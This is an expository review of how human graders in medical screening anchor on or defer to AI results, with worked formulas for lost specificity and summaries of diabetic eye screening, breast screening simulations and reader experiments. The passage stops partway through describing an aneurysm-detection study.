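# Anchoring bias in human graders who see an AI's result, and its effect on the specificity of screening

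## How AI enters a screening pathway, and why graders' deference matters

Screening programmes examine large numbers of people without symptoms to find the few who have a disease early enough to treat it. The examination often produces an image, such as a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and most of the work is reading that image. Software can now do part of the reading. In many proposed designs, the AI classifies each image before any person sees it, and a trained person (a "grader" in eye screening, a "reader" in breast screening) then looks at the images it flags. The programme relies on that person to clear the healthy people whom the AI flagged by mistake.

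Anchoring bias is the pull of earlier information on a later judgement. A grader who knows the AI's result and leans towards it will accept some of its mistaken flags, and more healthy people will be sent to hospital clinics. The size of the increase depends on the AI's error rate, how far graders lean towards its results, and where it comes in the sequence of readings. Diabetic eye screening in England is a useful example because it has a written grading pathway and a current proposal to add AI to it, and some of the people advising on that proposal have published an argument about anchoring.

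### What graders look for in the photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It progresses slowly, usually without early symptoms, and can cause loss of sight. The National Health Service (NHS) invites people with diabetes for screening from age 12. Under NHS England's guidance *Diabetic eye screening*, updated in 2023, people return after two years if their last two results were negative, and after one year if they have had only one negative result or have mild changes that need no referral.

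At the visit, a screener takes two colour photographs of each eye. One is centred on the macula, the area responsible for fine vision, and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters. Graders record the signs of disease on a form, and software converts them into grades by fixed rules. Each eye receives an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy, which is disease at the macula, and the worse eye's grades determine what happens next.

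| Grade | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Routine screening, if M0 |
| R1 | Background retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels | Routine screening, if M0 |
| R2 | Pre-proliferative retinopathy, with more widespread vessel changes | Surveillance if lower risk, hospital if higher risk |
| R3A | Active proliferative retinopathy, with fragile new vessels | Urgent hospital referral |
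| R3S | Proliferative retinopathy, treated and stable | Surveillance |
| M0 / M1 | Maculopathy absent / present | M1: surveillance or hospital, by risk |
| U | Photographs too poor to grade | Examination with a slit lamp, a type of microscope |

"Referable" retinopathy means R2, R3 or M1. A referable grade does not always lead to a hospital appointment, because the screening service photographs people at lower risk every three to six months in its own surveillance clinics.

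Small differences separate some grades. The programme's grading guidance, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, last updated in December 2025, classes a patch of exudates (deposits that leak from damaged vessels) as M1 if it covers at least half the area of the optic disc and lies wholly within the macula. One sample photograph shows a patch that just misses these criteria, and the correct decision is not to refer. Eight blot haemorrhages are the minimum for R2 when there are no other qualifying signs. An outside suggestion is most likely to change a grader's decision in eyes this close to a threshold.

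### The human pathway, step by step

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest short account of who grades what. They wrote it for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening.

A primary grader looks at every set of photographs. If the grade is R0, the person screened usually returns to routine screening and nobody else looks at the photographs. A secondary grader examines every set in which the primary grader found disease, plus a random 10% of the R0 sets as a quality check. The secondary grader is masked, meaning they grade without seeing the primary grader's decision.

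If both graders find no referable disease, the person returns to routine screening. If both find referable disease, the photographs go to a referral outcome grader, a senior grader or clinician who confirms the referral and decides where to send the person. If they disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades, gives the final grade.

Accounts differ on whether the secondary grader reviews the most serious cases. Macdonald and colleagues describe the secondary grader reviewing R3 and ungradable sets along with the rest. In the newer external review, the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), those sets skip the secondary grader and go to the referral outcome grader.

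If the primary grader wrongly grades a healthy person as R2, the error reaches the referral outcome grader only if the secondary grader independently makes a similar mistake or the arbitration grader sides with the primary grader. Masking keeps the secondary grader's opinion separate from the primary grader's. The arbitration grader, however, has access to both earlier grades and could anchor on either. The English pathway therefore already includes an unmasked step, which was part of its design before anyone proposed adding AI.

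### Two places for the AI

The programme's literature calls the software ARIAS, for automated retinal image analysis software. In its simplest use, it labels each set of photographs "disease", "no disease" or "ungradable". Macdonald and colleagues focus on the two positions in the pathway that an earlier health technology assessment by Tufail and colleagues had identified as the most promising.

When AI is used as a filter, it comes before all human grading. People it classes as free of disease go back to routine screening, apart from a small sample for quality control. Everyone else goes to the primary grader and continues through the human pathway. Scotland already uses roughly this approach. A program called iGradingM sorts the images, and up to three levels of human graders deal with those showing any retinopathy and those it could not grade.

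When the AI replaces the primary grader, the secondary grader is the first person to look at the photographs, and sees the AI's positives, its technical failures and a random 10% of its negatives. Macdonald and colleagues' flow diagram for this design shows the following routes.

| AI result | Secondary grader's decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, outside the 10% sample | None; no person looks | Routine screening |
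| Negative, in the 10% sample | No referable disease | Routine screening |
| Negative, in the 10% sample | Referable disease | Arbitration |
| Positive | No referable disease | Routine screening |
| Positive | Referable disease | Referral outcome grader |

The last two rows matter most for specificity. When the AI wrongly flags a healthy person, the secondary grader's judgement decides the case. If the secondary grader disagrees with the AI, the person is sent home efficiently, without further debate. If the grader goes along with the AI, the person goes straight to the referral outcome grader. The arbitration grader never sees the photographs, because arbitration is meant to resolve disagreements and there is none.

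This part of the design may not be final. The external review describes everything after the AI's step as working exactly as it does in the manual pathway, where a positive first grade and a negative second grade would go to arbitration. That would give the AI's false positives a second route to referral, since an arbitration grader could overrule a secondary grader who had correctly cleared the person. It would not help when the secondary grader defers to the AI. In either version, the referral outcome grader remains as a last check, but receives a file in which the AI and a colleague already agree.

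The filter design leaves more people between a mistaken flag and a referral. If the primary grader leans towards the AI, a secondary grader can still disagree. But this second opinion is worth less if the secondary grader can also see the AI's result, because both graders may then lean the same way, making their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

### Sensitivity, specificity and what counts as a false positive

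Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In a made-up example, 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have referable retinopathy. An AI that flags 95 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 95%. If it also flags 180 of the 900 people without referable retinopathy, it correctly clears the other 720, so its specificity is 80%. The 180 false positives make up about two-thirds of everyone flagged, because people without the disease greatly outnumber those with it.

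Both measures also apply to the whole pathway. If human graders overturn 160 of the 180 mistaken flags and make no new mistakes, 20 healthy people go forward. The pathway's specificity is then 880 out of 900, or about 98%, although the AI's is still 80%.

An AI normally produces a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the threshold above which the score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. Missing sight-threatening disease is usually more serious than a false positive, so a screening programme has reason to accept many false positives to gain sensitivity. Current systems fit this pattern. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in newer studies, most systems match human graders at finding the more severe disease, and most are worse than human graders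 at recognising people who have no eye disease.

What counts as a false positive depends on the question the AI answers. An AI used as a filter would usually separate R0M0 from everything else, so a person with a few microaneurysms (R1M0) is a correct positive for "any disease" but does not need referral. Deferring to a filter is therefore less likely to cause harm. A grader could accept a mistaken "disease" flag on a healthy eye, record R1M0, and send the person back to routine screening, with an earlier repeat visit at most. The flag causes a needless referral only if it leads the grader to record R2, R3 or M1. A system that reports "referable disease" or proposes a full grade directly suggests whether to refer, and it gives an unsure grader a more specific answer to adopt.

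### Anchoring bias and automation bias

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people making an estimate often start from an initial value and tend to adjust too little from it. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, apply the idea to ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who use AI to look for diabetic retinopathy, with the AI's recommendation as the anchor. Their study consists of interviews and observation, so it does not measure the size of the effect, but the ophthalmologists recognised anchoring as a danger in their work.

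Suppose a patch of exudates covers slightly less than half the optic disc. A grader who hasn't seen the AI's result judges it too small and records M0. If "referable" is already on the screen, the same grader starts from the idea that the patch is probably large enough, doesn't fully correct for that, and records M1. The grader still examines the eye and forms a view, but the AI's result has shifted that view.

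Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division into commission errors, where a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Under the grading guidance, graders who suspect a certain abnormality of the small retinal vessels on the red-free image (a version with the red removed so that vessels stand out) must return to the colour image and record the abnormality only if they can see it there too. A grader who trusts the AI's flag and skips that step makes a commission error, and a healthy person may be sent to a clinic. A grader who glances at a set from the AI's negative sample, assumes it is clean and misses an R2 makes an omission error, which lowers sensitivity but does not affect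 specificity.

Automation bias requires a machine, but an anchor can come from any source, including a colleague. For example, an arbitration grader may anchor on the primary grader's R2. Anchoring can also be partial, as with the exudates, while automation bias in its plain form replaces the grader's own check altogether. The two overlap when a grader agrees with a wrong AI result, so Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias.

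Researchers measure them differently. One common index of anchoring, the weight of advice, needs a numerical judgement made both before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, where zero means no change and one means complete adoption. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer.

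Screening data seldom allow either measurement. The grader sees the AI's result from the start, so there is no first judgement to compare with, and the outcome is a grade or a yes-or-no decision, which hides any partial shift. A needless referral looks the same in the records whether the grader was nudged over a threshold or never looked properly. The difference hardly matters for pathway specificity, so "deference" is a convenient word for both. But a grader who has stopped looking needs a different remedy from one who looks carefully with a number already in mind.

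Moving towards the AI's result is not always a bias, because the result is evidence and ignoring it wastes information. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a person who receives honest, independent advice should generally move about halfway towards it, and other work finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way. Those figures come from general research on advice and should not be applied to retinal grading, but they do show that people can give advice too little weight as well as too much. A grader who gives the AI too little weight may miss disease that it correctly flagged.

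### The argument from the screening committee's authors

Macdonald and colleagues start from the position that high specificity matters less for an AI in either of the two roles when it sorts images into "any disease" and "no disease". A positive result from the AI sends the photographs to a human grader, who can overturn it, rather than directly triggering a referral. A programme could therefore choose a sensitive operating point and let human graders remove the false positives. This would take extra grading time, which Macdonald and colleagues want included in any estimate of savings.

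They then note that the plan works only if graders judge flagged images about as well as they would have without the AI, and that anchoring bias "might affect this assumption and should be evaluated". An AI with low specificity could lower the specificity of the secondary graders. Masking the graders to the AI's result might prevent this.

Macdonald and colleagues are right to use conditional verbs, since they do not measure anchoring among retinal graders, estimate its size, or cite an experiment on it at this point in their argument. The same is true of masking, which they suggest as a possible protection but do not test. Their paper establishes that the assumption behind the two AI roles needs checking, but it is not evidence that AI lowers graders' specificity.

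The effect may not be large. Graders who see mistaken flags all day may learn to discount them, in which case they would defer less to a less specific AI, and this would limit some of the harm. The 10% sample of negatives also gives them some practice at seeing the AI's negative results. Masking can hide the AI's result but not how the photographs reached the grader. In the invented example above, the secondary grader's queue would hold the 275 flagged people and about 73 from the negative sample, so a masked grader who knows how the queue is built can guess that roughly four in five were flagged. Today's secondary graders can make similar guesses about the primary grader's results. Macdonald and colleagues allow for this kind of influence when they suggest that a live trial look for a change in graders' attention when they grade AI-positive cases.

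A small effect could matter at the scale of a national programme. The UK National Screening Committee's external review reports that just over a million people in England attended screening in 2020/21, and Macdonald and colleagues put disease-free and low-risk cases at about 90% of the workload. On those figures, each percentage point of lost pathway specificity would send roughly 9,000 more people a year to surveillance or hospital unnecessarily. They would face anxiety and wasted appointments, and patients with serious disease would wait longer.

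The external review, dated March 2026, leaves the question open. It repeats that the next human grader can overturn the AI's false positives, and adds that the benefit depends on how secondary graders manage the additional referrals, on which it found little evidence. It recommends trying suitable systems in the working service and measuring, among other things, how the AI affects later graders' behaviour. When the committee opened its consultation on the review in May 2026, it did not recommend automated grading for the programme.

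## The arithmetic of deference, and what simulation adds

Macdonald and colleagues warned that anchoring could lower the specificity of the whole pathway, but they did not quantify the loss. A short formula can estimate it from three quantities: the AI's specificity, how often graders judging alone would clear its false positives, and how often graders defer to the AI instead. Screening records seldom include the last two, so the formula is better for showing which pathways are fragile than for predicting an actual referral rate.

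### A formula for the loss

Take the simplest pathway with an AI in it. The software classifies everyone, the people it calls negative go home, and one human grader decides about the rest. A healthy person can leave this pathway correctly in two ways. Either the AI calls them negative, which happens with probability S_AI (the AI's specificity), or the AI flags them and the grader overturns the flag. If c is the clearance rate, meaning the share of the AI's false positives that the grader overturns, then the pathway's specificity S is:

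S = S_AI + (1 − S_AI) × c

The grader can only remove flags here, so S never falls below S_AI. The equation leaves out the 10% of AI negatives that English graders would see as a quality check, which could add a few false positives. It also omits the referral outcome grader at the end.

Now suppose the grader adopts the AI's result without an independent judgement in a share a of cases, the deference rate. In the remaining cases the grader judges alone and clears a share h of the healthy people. A flagged healthy person goes home only if the grader judges independently and also gets it right:

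c = (1 − a) × h

Without deference, c would simply equal h. Putting both values into the first equation and subtracting gives the specificity that deference costs:

loss = (1 − S_AI) × a × h

The loss of specificity depends on the deference rate multiplied by the AI's false-positive rate. Frequent deference therefore lowers specificity only a little if the AI rarely flags healthy people, but even occasional deference can lower it a lot if the AI flags most of them.

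The model treats deference as all or nothing. Anchoring is often partial, but a partial shift in judgment changes the outcome only when it moves a grader over the threshold for referral. So *a* can also stand for the share of correct clearances that the AI's result turns into referrals, whether the grader deferred completely or was only partly swayed.

### Ten thousand healthy people

Suppose 10,000 people without retinopathy attend screening. For illustration, assume that independent graders would clear 90% of the AI's false positives (h = 0.9) and that graders defer in 20% of cases (a = 0.2). The AI's false-positive rates, 4.3% and 61.4%, are the lowest and highest found among eight commercial systems in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025).

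The quieter AI flags 430 of the 10,000 people and the noisier one flags 6,140. The table shows how many are still positive after human grading at several deference rates.

| Deference rate | AI flags 4.3% of healthy people | AI flags 61.4% of healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43 | 614 |
| 10% | 82 | 1,167 |
| 20% | 120 | 1,719 |
| 50% | 237 | 3,377 |
| 100% | 430 | 6,140 |

At 20% deference, specificity drops from 99.6% to 98.8% in the quieter AI's pathway, which a programme might not notice, and from 93.9% to 82.8% in the noisier AI's pathway. That is 77 extra false positives with the quieter AI and 1,105 with the noisier one.

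The proportional increase is the same in both columns, a factor of 2.8. An independent grader wrongly keeps 10% of the flagged healthy people, and a grader who defers a fifth of the time keeps 28%. The factor is larger when graders are more accurate, so deference does the most harm in programmes with excellent graders. If graders would clear only 70% of the flagged healthy people on their own, the same deference raises their errors from 30% to 44%, a factor of about 1.5.

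The comparison assumes that graders defer equally to both systems, but they may learn to discount the noisier one's flags. To bring its extra referrals down to the quieter AI's level, they would have to defer to it in only 1.4% of cases instead of 20%. At 5%, deference would still add 276 false positives.

The clearance rate is unlikely to be the same for both systems either. An AI that flags 61.4% of healthy people must be flagging many eyes that look plainly normal to a person, so h could well be higher than 0.9. Raising it to 0.97 cuts the number of false positives before deference from 614 to 184. But the number added by deference rises slightly, to 1,191, because there are more correct clearances to lose.

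The credibility of that last figure depends on how the grader defers to the AI. A grader who has stopped looking will accept the AI's flag on a plainly normal eye as readily as on a difficult one. A grader who still looks, but is influenced by the AI's answer, will probably go wrong only on eyes near the threshold, and few of the noisier AI's extra flags would be near it. For any given value of a, the two graders do equal harm, but the first is far more dangerous when paired with a noisy AI.

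The 0.9 figure may also be unrealistic. The English programme's quality standard for human graders is a specificity above 80%, according to Rudnicka and colleagues.

### Why "mild disease" need not mean a referral

The calculations so far assume that every flag a grader accepts leads to a referral. That is too pessimistic for an AI that looks for any retinopathy, because a grader can accept its flag and still record R1M0, which needs no referral.

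To allow for this, let r be the chance that a grader who defers records a referable grade, and let h be the chance that an independent grader records a non-referable one. The share of flagged healthy people who end up referred is then:

(1 − a) × (1 − h) + a × r

Setting r to 1 gives the earlier model. If r is 0.3, the noisier AI's pathway refers 860 healthy people instead of 1,719. If r is 0.1, it refers 614, the same number as with no deference, because independent graders refer 10% of these people by mistake.

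The value of r probably depends on the eye. A grader would have to imagine a good deal of disease to grade an eye with no lesions as R2 or M1. An eye with a few small lesions (R1M0) is at greater risk of being overgraded, because a modest shift toward the AI's result could raise its grade to R2 or M1. The rates of 4.3% and 61.4% describe only eyes graded R0M0, so they don't cover this group.

With an AI that reports "referable disease", accepting the flag means referring the person, so r is close to 1.

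### What a later arbitrator changes

An arbitrator can make false positives more or less common, depending on which cases the programme sends for arbitration. Let s be the probability that the arbitrator clears a healthy person.

In one arrangement, the arbitrator sees only disagreements. If the AI flags a healthy person and the grader clears them, the arbitrator must also clear them before they can go home. If the grader agrees with the AI, the referral goes ahead. Specificity becomes:

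S = S_AI + (1 − S_AI) × c × s

In the other, the arbitrator reviews every case that the grader proposes to refer, and the grader's clearances stand. A healthy person then has a second chance:

S = S_AI + (1 − S_AI) × [c + (1 − c) × s]

A value for s comes from breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where the third reader had a specificity of 56.3% in records used by Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, *Nature Communications*, 2024). That is low because third readers saw only women about whom two colleagues had disagreed. Applying it to retinal screening is purely illustrative, but it shows how much the arrangement matters. The figures below are for the noisier AI and 10,000 healthy people, with h = 0.9 as before.

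| Arbitration | False positives, no deference | False positives, 20% deference | Added by deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 614 | 1,719 | 1,105 |
| Disagreements only | 3,029 | 3,651 | 622 |
| Every proposed referral | 268 | 751 | 483 |

Arbitrating only the disagreements reduces the number of false referrals that deference adds, but only because the arbitrator would have referred many of those people anyway. The total number of false referrals is much higher. Reviewing every proposed referral lowers both numbers.

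All of this assumes that the earlier results do not influence the arbitrator. An arbitrator who sees that an AI and a colleague have both flagged a person may be less likely to clear that person, so s would fall just when a high s is needed. The arbitrator's deference would then compound the first grader's.

### Shared difficulty looks like deference

An audit might find that graders clear 95% of healthy people overall but only 75% of the healthy people whom the AI flags. The same gap can appear when graders never see the AI's results, because a blurred photograph or a harmless mark that resembles a haemorrhage may mislead both software and people. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the AI influenced the graders.

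A study of digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, gives some idea of the size of this effect. The AI and the radiologists each had a false-positive rate between 9% and 10%. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports 541 false-positive examinations: 233 for the AI only, 237 for the radiologists only and 71 for both. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Compares False Positives Between AI and Radiologists in DBT Screening*, which covers the same group's conference abstract, reports that the radiologists read without help from the AI, so anchoring on the AI cannot explain the 71 shared false positives.

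If the AI's mistakes and the radiologists' mistakes were unrelated, the radiologists would have recalled about 29 of the AI's 304 false positives, but they recalled 71. Their independent clearance rate, h, was about 77% on the AI's false positives, compared with about 90% on healthy women in general. Using the general figure for h would give a deference rate of 15%, even though these radiologists had not seen the AI's output.

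Shahrvini and colleagues stressed, with some justification, how little the AI's errors overlapped with the radiologists'. More than three-quarters of the AI's false positives were cases the radiologists had not flagged. Women flagged only by the AI were older on average than those flagged only by the radiologists (60 against 52), and more of them had had breast surgery (37% against 11%). Even when both flagged the same woman, they did not always flag the same spot, and only 49 individual findings matched.

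But a modest overlap is enough to spoil a measurement of deference. A study of deference should compare graders who see the AI's result with graders who do not, on the same false positives. Then h and c refer to the same images, and a = 1 − c/h. Separating deference from overlap also matters for choosing a remedy, because masking the AI's result could remove deference but would not make a confusing photograph any easier to grade.

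### When a grader ought to be swayed

Because a flag is evidence, it should make a grader somewhat more suspicious, and how much more depends on the AI. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Suppose 3% of people have the disease, about the share of encounters with R2 or R3 in Rudnicka and colleagues' London data, and the AI has a sensitivity of 95%. If its specificity is 40%, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.6, raising the probability from 3% to about 5%. If its specificity is 95%, a flag multiplies the odds by 19, raising the probability to 37%.

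Suppose a grader refers anyone whose chance of disease is above 20%, and sees a faint patch in the photograph that by itself triples the odds of disease. Without the AI, the patch gives a probability of about 8%, so the grader does not refer. If an AI with 40% specificity also flags the photograph, the probability is about 13%, and the grader should still not refer. If the AI has 95% specificity, the probability is about 64%, and the grader should refer. Some of the people referred for this reason will be healthy, and the formula for the loss counts them as errors caused by deference, although the grader did nothing wrong and the same policy will find disease that would otherwise have been missed.

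A fall in specificity does not prove bias on its own, and needs to be read together with any change in sensitivity. But deferring to a noisy AI is hard to defend, because its flags justify hardly any change of mind and do the most harm when graders accept them.

Real systems fall between these examples. About one in eight gradable encounters in the London data had referable disease. A flag raised that probability to 17% for the least informative of the eight systems and to 47% for the most informative.

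The faint-patch example relies on an unstated assumption that the patch and the flag are separate pieces of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1%, provided the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence.

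In image grading, the grader and the AI look at the same picture. If a smudge on the camera lens looks like a haemorrhage, the AI may flag the eye because of it, and a grader who noticed the same smudge may take the flag as confirmation. Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as independent. They measure the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has, from 0 (all new) to 1 (all redundant).

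Their main result, which holds for a family of error measures that includes squared error, splits the effect of AI assistance in two. There is the improvement that an ideal reasoner could get from the AI's output, and there is a penalty for the way a real person uses it. Assistance makes decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger. If people neglect the overlap, the outcome depends on how large it is:

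- With little overlap, even an imperfect reasoner gains from seeing the AI's output.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and hiding its output is better until the AI becomes good enough.
- With high overlap, showing the output is never the best choice. Either the person or the AI should decide alone.

This is a mathematical model with idealised cues, and Amin and colleagues do not estimate the overlap for any screening programme. However, they give an AI and an expert reading the same X-ray as an example of high redundancy, and in retinal grading the AI and the grader also read the same image. The model therefore gives a theoretical reason to consider masking the AI's result, at least for weaker systems.

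People can show correlation neglect without relying too heavily on AI overall. A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental paper on how people learn from AI recommendations, summarises the study as showing that the radiologists neglected the dependence between the AI's information and their own, and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In the formula, readers who resist the AI would have a deference rate near zero. The rate could be negative if seeing a flag made them more determined to clear the person than they would have been alone.

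### Simulating deference in breast screening

The formulas above use round numbers and one AI-first pathway. Frazer and colleagues simulated deference in more realistic pathways, using the records of 149,105 screening episodes from BreastScreen Victoria between 2016 and 2019. In that programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader, who can see both decisions, makes the final one. The records include cancers that appeared between screening visits, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as needless recalls.

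They ran their own AI, the BRAIx AI Reader, on the images and compared the existing system with five alternatives. The figures below are from before they added any influence of the AI on the readers.

| Pathway | How it works | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| AI standalone | The AI makes every decision | 75.0% | 96.0% |
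| AI single-reader | One person decides with the AI's advice | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| AI reader-replacement | The AI takes the place of one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| AI band-pass | The AI recalls the highest scores and clears the lowest; people read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| AI triage | One person reads the lowest-scoring 90%; the existing system handles the rest | 77.2% | 95.7% |

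The reader-replacement pathway recalled 5,507 women without cancer, compared with 5,861 in the existing system. The band-pass pathway recalled 5,082 and needed about 81% fewer human readings, though nobody looks at the images its AI decides on.

Frazer and colleagues then changed some of the human decisions. Whenever a reader disagreed with the AI, the simulated reader switched to the AI's answer with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 50%. They simulated three versions. In the neutral version, which modelled automation bias, readers switched regardless of who was right. In the positive version, readers switched only when the AI was right, and in the negative version only when it was wrong. The switching probability in the neutral version equals the deference rate a, because adopting an answer one already agrees with changes nothing.

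Automation bias helped the single reader because this AI had higher sensitivity than the average radiologist (75.0% against 66.3%) and higher specificity (96.0% against 95.6%). A reader who switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements ends up, on average, halfway between their own performance and the AI's.

A team of readers starts from a higher level. In the reader-replacement pathway, only the third reader sees the AI's output. As that reader defers more, the pathway moves from 82.3% sensitivity and 96.3% specificity towards the AI's own 75.0% and 96.0%, and the programme loses the benefit of the extra human opinion. Third readers would have to defer in roughly 30% of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of the existing system. The band-pass pathway also moves towards the AI's performance, but triage hardly changes, so even within this study automation bias does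 not always hurt teams.

Nearly all the harm was to sensitivity. In the reader-replacement pathway, even the negative version reduced sensitivity a lot and specificity only a little. It reduced specificity more where readers had the AI's help on every image. At the 50% setting, specificity fell to about 93.9% for the single reader and 93.5% for triage.

The single-reader result can be used to check the earlier assumptions. In the negative version, the outcome changes only for healthy women whom the AI flagged and the reader had cleared, so the loss in specificity is again (1 − S_AI) × a × h. The AI wrongly flagged 4% of healthy women, half of the disagreements were resolved in its favor, and specificity fell by 1.7 percentage points, which implies an h of roughly 0.85. Radiologists who had not seen the AI's output therefore recalled about 15% of the women it wrongly flagged, compared with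 4.4% of healthy women generally, which is another sign that the same cases are difficult for both.

Frazer and colleagues point out that two readers can judge separately and still miss the same cancer because it is hard to see, so they did not reuse a first or second reader's decision as the third reader's. Instead, they simulated the third reader from the average performance of real third readers. They applied that average equally to every case, so the simulated arbitrator is no worse on a confusing image than on a clear one. The simulated switching rate is also the same for every case, though real readers might give way more easily on a borderline image or when the AI shows a high score. The researchers list the effect of the AI's score among the things they did not model. They also chose the range of 0 to 50% themselves, so the simulation shows the effect of deference at each level but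 not how often readers defer.

The small effect on specificity is weak reassurance for placing a noisy AI ahead of retinal graders, partly because the effect depends on which images the graders see. When they read every image, automation bias leads them to accept some of the AI's false alarms in healthy people, but also to drop some of their own when the AI's result is normal. In Victoria these two effects were about equally common and largely cancelled out. If graders see only the images the AI has flagged, the second effect disappears, and neutral deference does exactly as much harm to healthy people as the negative version.

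The other reason is that the AI's specificity, at 96.0%, matched that of the whole human system, so readers could lose little specificity by deferring to the AI. The noisiest retinal system had a specificity of 38.6% on healthy eyes. If a single reader with a specificity of 95.6% deferred to an AI like that in a fifth of disagreements, the reader's specificity would fall to about 84%, even if they read every image.

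## Experiments that show readers deliberately wrong AI results

Frazer and colleagues had to assume their deference rates, because screening records don't show what a reader would have decided without the AI. Experiments can measure deference more directly. Researchers show readers images whose true status is already known from biopsies, later screening rounds or expert agreement, together with AI results, many of them deliberately wrong. If readers do worse on the images with wrong results than they would have done alone, the difference measures their deference.

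Because readers and the AI can make the same mistake independently, the safest comparison is between readings of the same images with and without the AI. Some experiments instead compare images shown with correct AI results to different images shown with wrong ones, but the second group may be harder to read. The source of the errors also matters. Some researchers attach invented false results to ordinary images, while others collect a real product's mistakes and show far more of them than a reader would normally see.

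The most widely quoted experiment reports the AI's false positives and false negatives together, although only the false positives affect specificity.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system presented as AI. The researchers had chosen its suggestions in advance, but the screen appeared to load and evaluate each mammogram and then displayed a heatmap. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 means probably benign and usually leads to a follow-up scan, and 4 and 5 are suspicious enough for a biopsy.

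The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table combines the results with the group sizes and mammography experience given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
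|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, and even radiologists with more than ten years of mammography experience chose the correct category less than half the time. It is less clear how much of the drop was due to deference, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI. If they would have scored about 80% on the 12 mammograms unaided, wrong advice turned 75% of the correct answers into errors in the inexperienced group and 45% in the very experienced group. But correct advice probably helped to produce that 80%, so the unaided score may have been lower. If it was 60%, the figures fall to 67% and 24%. The inexperienced radiologists deferred heavily under either assumption, but the estimate for the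 very experienced ones depends much more on the unaided score.

The result is even harder to translate into specificity. The percentages combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since a woman whose cancer moves from category 5 to category 4 still has a biopsy. A healthy woman is harmed only if a suggestion that is too high leads the radiologist to order more tests instead of leaving her alone.

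Dratsch and colleagues report one result for the high suggestions alone, an index of bias that averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. False flags therefore biased readers, especially inexperienced ones, but the index can't be converted into a number of needless recalls.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment by an overlapping team, in which 92 radiologists classified both breasts in 15 cases. Of the 30 AI suggestions, four were too high and four too low, mostly by one category. The team kept the share of wrong suggestions at 27% because a larger share might have made the radiologists distrust the tool altogether. The radiologists' mistakes followed the suggestions in both directions. The radiologists had to click a button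 to see each suggestion, so the suggestions influenced people who had asked for them.

### False alarms from a real product

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on specificity, because it reports false flags separately and the same radiologists also read the same scans without the AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain. A commercial program had already marked the scans in ordinary use at an outpatient practice. On ten of them, it had marked at least one harmless structure, usually a loop in a vessel or a small funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. On the other ten, it had marked only real aneurysms.

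Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's marks and once without. The researchers first showed them five correct examples to build trust in the program, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. They did not tell the radiologists how they had chosen the scans.

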